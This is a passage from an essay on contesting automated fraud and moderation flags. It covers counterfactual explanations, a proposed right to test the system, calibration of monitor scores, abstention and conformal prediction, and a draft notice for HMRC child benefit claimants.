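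In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show that her debts are too high for her income. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have qualified, she can compare it with her own figures and discover the mistake. But if the bank tells her only that she would have qualified for a smaller loan, which could be equally true, she won't learn that her record was wrong. Showing her the record would be a simpler way to let her find the error.

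Discrimination is harder to find because it can depend on a combination of characteristics. A hiring model might reject a woman who would have been accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of characteristics as well as each one separately. With *n* characteristics that can each be changed in one way, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible changes to test, or seven for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An organisation that chooses which explanation to give can easily choose one that doesn't reveal discrimination.

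Some errors also require expert knowledge to recognise. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan called Yaojun, because vegan diets often contain little iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply. The explanation "you would not be at high risk if you ate meat" helps only someone who knows how both vegan diets and thalassaemia affect iron levels.

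Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the system a limited number of their own what-if questions, with help from a caseworker who knows the system and the subject. They leave aside decisions in which a human considers the model's output. In those cases, a person could be given an explanation of the score and still not know why the caseworker who made the decision accepted it.

### A mistake nearby or a mistake in this case

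Freiesleben and colleagues give a formal account of why explanations are often too weak to reverse a decision. Let *x* be a person's correct data, *p(x)* the true probability of fraud among people with those data, and *τ* the threshold. The agency knows neither for certain. It has only the data in its records, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂:

$$\text{flag the data justify: } p(x) > \tau \qquad\qquad \text{flag the agency makes: } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

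If these give different answers, the decision is wrong by the agency's own standard, and the paper calls it "epistemically contestable". The decision about the woman with someone else's payroll record is an example, assuming the model would have cleared her on her correct data.

A decision is "normatively contestable" if it does not match the truth about the person. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the woman's correct data give a 70% chance of fraud, but she is one of the 30% who are innocent. The agency has applied its policy correctly and is still wrong about her. Her data are already correct, so she needs evidence that the model did not consider, such as a letter from her employer.

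A counterfactual explanation may prove neither kind of error. Suppose the agency tells her that it would not have flagged her if she had moved house once last year instead of twice. If such a small difference should not matter, the model must be wrong about one of the two cases. But its mistake may be that it does not flag people who moved once. The paper proves similar limits for two other common types of explanation. All three can show that the model is wrong about her case or a similar one, but not that it is wrong about hers.

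This conflicts less with Huang and Grote than it seems. They regard a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review, which they distinguish from the evidence needed to reverse the decision. An odd explanation can justify reopening the woman's case even if it doesn't settle the outcome.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to stronger evidence. They read the right to express a point of view as a right to submit new facts. They also think that an explanation could include what-if tests and information about how often equally good models disagree. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not go that far, so an organisation that refuses to provide such tests has not clearly broken the law.

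### A right to evidence

Stewart divides failed challenges into five kinds, which are useful for sorting the cases from other countries and companies:

| Failure | What is missing | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Any reason for the decision | Michigan's questionnaire did not describe the wage mismatch |
| Explanation without evidence | A way to check the reason | Meta accused a teacher of fraud and deception without identifying the post |
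| Evidence without a forum | Somebody to consider the evidence | South African applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal |
| A forum without standards | Clear rules for deciding the appeal | Meta had no clear framework for "egregious" violations |
| Standards without remedies | A correction after a successful challenge | Platforms can ignore a default decision in the user's favour |

Laws on explanation deal mainly with the first kind. Stewart tested whether better explanations helped in the 168 legal cases described earlier. In resolved cases where challengers had access to evidence, they won 92% to 94% of the time, whether the explanation was detailed, partial or absent. They lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence.

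Four cases is a very small sample, and Stewart's tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of resolved cases without access. Stewart's measure of access also partly reflects how strong a case already was, because borderline cases were recorded as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. The payroll example is a better argument for a right to evidence.

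Stewart proposes that people be allowed to request a test version of the system within 30 days of an adverse decision and try up to 50 changes to their data. The test would have to use the same version of the model that made the decision. In one example, a hiring system gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference, but would not have to hire her.

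Such a test is most useful against a learned model that reacts to something it should ignore. It would be less useful to someone flagged by a data match, because the rule may work as intended on a false record, and that person needs to see the record first.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

To give an idea of the cost, Stewart cites disputes over American credit reports. About 8 million disputes a year arise among 200 million consumers, or 4%, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle, for a total of $40 million to $80 million a year. This comparison is probably too optimistic for fraud flags, because when most flags are wrong, far more than 4% of the people flagged may have good reason to object, and testing a model is harder than checking an entry in a credit file.

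Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation cannot give people what they need to contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them at all. This is a good answer when the penalty is the loss of someone's income. But Huang and Grote acknowledge the worry that this sets a double standard, since few institutions let people question a human official's reasoning in such detail. An agency that dropped its model to avoid the burden could replace it with caseworkers whose biases are harder to test, as happened in Amsterdam.

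Simpler options exist for less serious decisions. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people need understandable reasons and a credible second look before they will accept an automated system's authority, even if it is accurate. Where individual explanations are not feasible, Abiri suggests publishing stable principles for the system and giving people a predictable way to have decisions reconsidered. That could make people more willing to accept decisions, but this is not always good, because a well-written explanation may persuade an innocent person to stop contesting a decision.

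Repeated tests also create a privacy risk, because someone could use the results to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Limiting the number of tests reduces this risk, but also makes a wrongly flagged person less likely to find the error. People with more money and education would probably use their tests better, which is one reason to provide case workers.

Fraudsters could use the tests to learn how to avoid a flag. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run them, much as an ombudsman can examine a bank's file without showing it to the customer. Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart suggests that regulators make unannounced checks.

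A flag can often be explained without disclosing trade secrets. A what-if test shows how the system responds without revealing its code, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling lets a court or regulator examine anything more sensitive in private. Many people need less than this. The woman whose benefit stopped, for example, needs to know which employer sent the payroll record and whose date of birth is on it, and neither fact is the software company's secret.

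## What a monitor should disclose about its own uncertainty

Someone who has seen the record behind a flag may still not know how much that record proves. An agency can be unsure whether its data are right, whether they support its conclusion, and whether the law applies to the facts. A score such as 0.73 describes at most the second kind of doubt.

All three arose in Britain's child benefit scheme, where HMRC used travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. Some of the data were wrong, and the National Audit Office lists journeys attributed to the wrong person. In other cases the outward flight was real, but the claimant had come home by ferry, so HMRC was wrong to conclude that they had emigrated. And some people who live abroad keep their benefit, for example because they work for the British government there or because a social security agreement covers them. A better model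 might have helped with the ferry passengers, but HMRC would still have needed to know how the law treats a civil servant posted to Kenya.

### Who needs to know what

Four kinds of reader have to decide what a flag is worth, and they need different information.

| Reader | What they have to decide | What the agency should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Whether to act on the flag | The records behind it, their known faults and any checks still to do |
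| Flagged person | How to answer | The record in plain words, its known faults, the evidence that would clear them and the deadline |
| Appeal body | Whether the decision was justified | All of this, plus the score, the threshold, the version of the rule or model and the results of similar flags |
| Public | Whether to keep the system | The number of checks and flags, precision from a random audit, missed violations and harm to innocent people |

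The reviewer's row leaves out the score because a reviewer who sees it may defer to it.

The Digital Services Act already requires online platforms in the EU to publish part of what the public needs. According to the European Commission, they must report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Agarwal and colleagues quote a 2024 regulation that requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, and to explain how they calculated these figures. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by language.

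The original wording was weaker. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, objected that plain accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, and that the Act did not specify whose judgment counts as the right answer. Naming the three measures solves only the first problem. A platform can't get the right answers from its own logs, because somebody has to judge whether each removal was correct, as DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out.

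Platforms also apply the rules inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but labeled no decisions as fully automated in the statements they file about individual cases. YouTube's recall was close to zero for user content and nearly perfect for advertisements, so a single combined figure would not have described either accurately.

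British practice is less consistent. In the transparency record for its benefit advances model, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes the output as a probability of fraud but gives no figures showing whether 70% of requests scored at 70% are fraudulent. DWP withheld the model's name, its architecture and the description of the data used to develop it under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects information that could hinder law enforcement.

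### What a score of 70% should mean

To check calibration, an agency needs cases whose true answers it has established independently. It groups them by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that proved to be violations. Suppose it investigates 1,000 flags from a learned model:

| Average score in the group | Flags | Proved right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 150 | 30% |
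| 80% | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| 95% | 200 | 140 | 70% |

The scores average 73%, but only 44% of the flags were right, so the model is badly overconfident. Its ranking is still useful, since flags with higher scores were right more often. The agency could correct the scores by reporting 70% wherever the model gives about 95%.

A common way to do this is temperature scaling. The agency picks one number, *T*, that makes the scores fit a set of cases with known answers as closely as possible. It then converts every score *p* into a corrected score *p′*:

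$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of a model's confidence by a number *T*, on six general-purpose language models that judged whether to flag about 1,400 pieces of text. All six were overconfident. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of the harmless items and needed a *T* of 9, which turns a score of 99% into 62%. Across the models, the correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between a sixth and a third of its original size.

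Rescaling the scores did not change any decisions. A score above 50% stays above 50%, and the order of the cases stays the same. Someone whom the model wrongly flagged at 99% is still flagged when the score falls to 62%, unless the agency also raises its threshold above 62%.

The correction also depends on the base rate. Half the items in Hu's test were harmful. On a platform where only 1% of posts are harmful, a score of 90% that was well calibrated in the test would correspond to about an 8% probability of harm, even if the harmful and harmless posts resembled those in the test. An agency therefore has to check calibration on the cases it will screen.

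### How well language models judge their own answers

Language models can give a confidence figure for almost anything, but it is usually too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34%, but they were right only about 10% of the time. Overconfidence on hard questions is bad for innocent people with unusual circumstances, because their cases are hard to judge.

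Models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the squared gap between stated confidence and result, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and accurately stating the chance of being right. The human comparison rests on one person with a minute per question, but the spread between models is wide enough that an agency can't assume its own model is well calibrated.

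A more recent model was badly overconfident on a much harder task. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* that its estimates averaged 61.7% on the 87 valid problems, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its estimates were again useful for ranking problems by how likely it was to solve them. It solved 6 of the 26 problems it rated at 70% or higher, and 3 of the other 61.

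Predicting a mathematical discovery is very different from judging whether a message is a threat, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about monitors. How the model chose its problems is more relevant. A monitor flags the cases with the highest scores, and if scores contain random errors, many of those will be too high by chance. Its scores can therefore look well calibrated across all cases and still be too high for the people it flags.

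Asking the model to check its own flag is not a good remedy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers from a user, largely regardless of whether the answer was correct. Confidence in some wrong answers was near zero when they came from the user and as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's own.

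### Leaving doubtful cases to a person

An agency can also let its model abstain, meaning that the system makes no decision when confidence is low. It would proceed like this:

1. Run the model on past cases with known answers and sort them by confidence.
2. Find the confidence level above which the error rate is acceptable.
3. In live use, automate only the cases above that level and send the rest to a person.
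4. Keep auditing a random sample of the automated cases, because the error rate may change.

In Hu's test, the model Gemma-2-9B got 17.3% of all items wrong, but only 8.4% of the half it was most confident about. OLMo-2-7B improved much less, from about 32% to 24.7%, although it had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy of the five models Hu ranked. Abstention therefore works only if the model is less confident about the cases it gets wrong, which good calibration on average does not guarantee.

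*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found the same contrast on moderation decisions from six online communities. One model was 69.5% accurate overall and 84.5% accurate on the 48.7% of cases where its confidence was at least 0.8. This implies that it was only about 55% accurate on the rest, so those were the right cases to hand to a person. Another model's confidence often failed to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes training a second model to decide when to call in a person, using several signals and the severity of each kind of mistake.

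When a monitor abstains, it creates work for human reviewers. If a platform sends half of 10,000 daily cases to reviewers who spend four minutes on each, the reviews will take about 330 hours a day. If it hires too few reviewers, they will rush the doubtful cases. The person whose conduct is in question is protected only if no penalty applies while the case waits.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, with a guaranteed limit on how often the set leaves out the true label. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the common version. If HMRC had a model that estimated the probability that a claimant had moved away, for example, it could use this method to produce sets that leave out the true label at most 10% of the time.

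1. HMRC takes 99 past cases that played no part in training the model and whose true answers it knows.
2. For each, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A high result means a bad miss.
3. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Say this is 0.70.
4. For a new claimant, it keeps every label whose own result is 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

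A claimant with an 80% chance of having moved gets the single label "moved away". One with a 60% chance gets both "moved away" and "still in the UK", because there is a 40% chance that they haven't moved. HMRC would then know that its data can't settle the case, and could keep paying while it asked the claimant.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument. If the new case comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With *α* as the permitted error rate:

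$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the true label}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though more people will then get both labels. But it is an average over everybody, so it gives little protection to the people flagged. Among 1,000 claimants, HMRC could give 50 the single label "moved away", be wrong about all 50, and still meet the 90% target if it made few mistakes about the rest. Hullman and colleagues warn that some applied papers have wrongly described the guarantee as personalised. No method can provide it for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

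An agency can set a separate guarantee for each group, but this takes more data and may not help the groups as intended. In the experiments in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), prediction sets usually improved people's judgments, but less for some groups of cases than for others. Equalising the guarantee across groups widened this gap.

The assumption about the mix of cases, known as exchangeability, is also easy to break. HMRC broke it when its data expanded from 12 months of absences to five years. A guarantee based on the pilot would have stopped applying that day without anyone at HMRC knowing.

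### Does it help reviewers to see the doubt?

Experiments on showing people an AI system's confidence have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw confidence levels became better at following the system when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. In another study, confidence figures failed to improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

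Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Each participant saw either one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, doubtful words shaded red, or no sign of uncertainty. Shading the words made people agree with the model more. Showing a figure for each step made them search the web and open source links less, as if they took the figures as a substitute for checking. No version reliably improved accuracy.

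People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out quickly when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only its stated confidence, and told them after every round whether the AI had been right. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

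Welfare reviewers rarely get such feedback. HMRC took until the end of February to close most of the ineligible cases it had opened between August and October, and a reviewer may never hear how a case ended. An agency that shows its staff a confidence figure should also show them how their earlier cases turned out. A specific warning, such as "this passenger may have cancelled", may work better than a percentage because it tells the reviewer what to check, but that also needs testing.

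### A notice for a child benefit flag

The following draft is for an invented claimant under HMRC's current process. The figures are real and run to 27 July 2026.

> We are checking whether you still live in the UK. We have not decided that you have left, and we are still paying your child benefit. An airline's records show that you booked a flight from Manchester to Málaga on 4 April 2026, and we found no record of a return by air, ferry or the Channel Tunnel in the next 12 weeks. These records can be wrong. Airlines send them before departure, so they include people who did not travel. They can miss a return through Ireland, and they sometimes show another person's journey. We also found no current UK job in your payroll records, but those do not cover self-employed people. Between March and July 2026 we opened almost 4,100 enquiries under this process and closed about 650. In nearly half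 of the closed cases, we decided that the person was no longer entitled, but some of those people may just not have replied. The final share may be different, and we cannot tell from it whether you have moved. If you did not travel, or have come back, we need three months of bank statements showing everyday spending in the UK, and your return booking or proof of cancellation if you have it. If you do live abroad, you may still be entitled, for example if you work for the UK government. If you do not reply within one month, we will stop the payments, and you will have another month to send evidence before we decide. You can ask us to reconsider that decision, and then appeal.

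HMRC already gives claimants this much time and asks for bank statements and travel bookings. The paragraphs on faults in the records and on past results are proposals. They might have stopped someone like Tina Pearson, the Yorkshire mother without a passport, from thinking the letter was a scam.

### When a published rate expires

HMRC's pilot results would have misled recipients if HMRC had printed them on the letters it sent in August 2025. In the pilot, 54% of the matches it investigated proved right, or 61% excluding people whom the payroll check had cleared. In the August rollout, only 38% of matches had led to a finding of ineligibility by April 2026.

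The fall is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points for the pilot and 0.6 for the rollout. The unsettled cases don't explain it either, because counting all 628 as ineligible would raise the rate only to 41%. HMRC attributes the fall to accepting weaker evidence from claimants in the rollout. If so, the matches may have been as good as before, but the old figure was still an inaccurate forecast of how such an enquiry would end.

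An agency should therefore withdraw a published rate whenever it changes the data, the rule, the checks made before a flag or the evidence it accepts. Until it has new results, it should tell people that it doesn't know the current rate. But an agency can miss a change, as HMRC did with the longer search period, so it should also give the rate an expiry date and regularly compare it with fresh cases.

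Early counts of fresh cases can also mislead, as HMRC's did while it was settling eligible claims much faster than ineligible ones. To get a reliable figure, an agency has to follow one batch of flags until nearly all are settled. By that standard, the rate in the draft notice is provisional.

### Objections to disclosure

DWP's withheld fields reflect a reasonable worry that disclosure helps offenders, but the risk varies by field. A fraudster learns nothing useful from the fact that 38% of flags were right, and claimants already know whether they flew to Málaga. Disclosing known faults is riskier, because somebody who really has emigrated could read the notice and claim to have cancelled the flight. Claimants therefore have to send bank statements rather than just phone. In banking, even the flagged record can reveal the rule that selected it, so the details may have to go to an independent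 reviewer instead.

Publishing a precision figure may also make reviewers defer to the monitor more. An agency can reduce this effect by withholding the figure until reviewers have made a provisional decision. A low figure could encourage them to check, since a precision of 38% means that most flags are wrong. But a figure of 95% gives a reviewer with a long queue an excuse to stop checking. It gives an appeal body the same excuse, and the appeal body needs the figure to do its job. The agency would still need to test both reviewers and the appeal body with seeded cases.

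A group rate is also a poor guide to any one person. HMRC's 38% covered the whole UK, but about 90% of the Northern Ireland claimants under enquiry were entitled to their benefit, so the national figure would have made them look far more suspect than they were. A caseworker can still legitimately use a group rate to judge how much weight to give a flag before anyone has looked at the person's own evidence. HMRC could publish separate rates where it knows that the data work differently, but there is no natural place to stop dividing people into groups. A self-employed mother in Belfast with a child at school in Dublin belongs to dozens of them, and an agency could choose the one that suits its case.

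Smaller groups lead to the last difficulty, which is that small audits give imprecise results. For a random sample of *n* flags, of which a share *p* proved right, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it opened 50 enquiries a week. If 25 of one week's 50 flags proved right, the estimated share of correct flags would be 50%, give or take 14 percentage points. That range, 36% to 64%, includes both the pilot's 54% and the rollout's 38%, so HMRC could not have determined from one week's cases whether the flags were as accurate as in the pilot or only as accurate as in the rollout.

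The agency can publish the range and combine several weeks of cases. Eight weeks would give 400 cases and a margin of error of about 5 points. But in April, within eight weeks of the restart, HMRC began accepting evidence online and brought back some Northern Ireland claimants it had left out, so the combined figure would have mixed different processes. The margin also covers only sampling error, not mistakes in deciding which flags were right. By April 2026, HMRC had reopened 507 cases from the first rollout in which it had initially judged the claimant ineligible.
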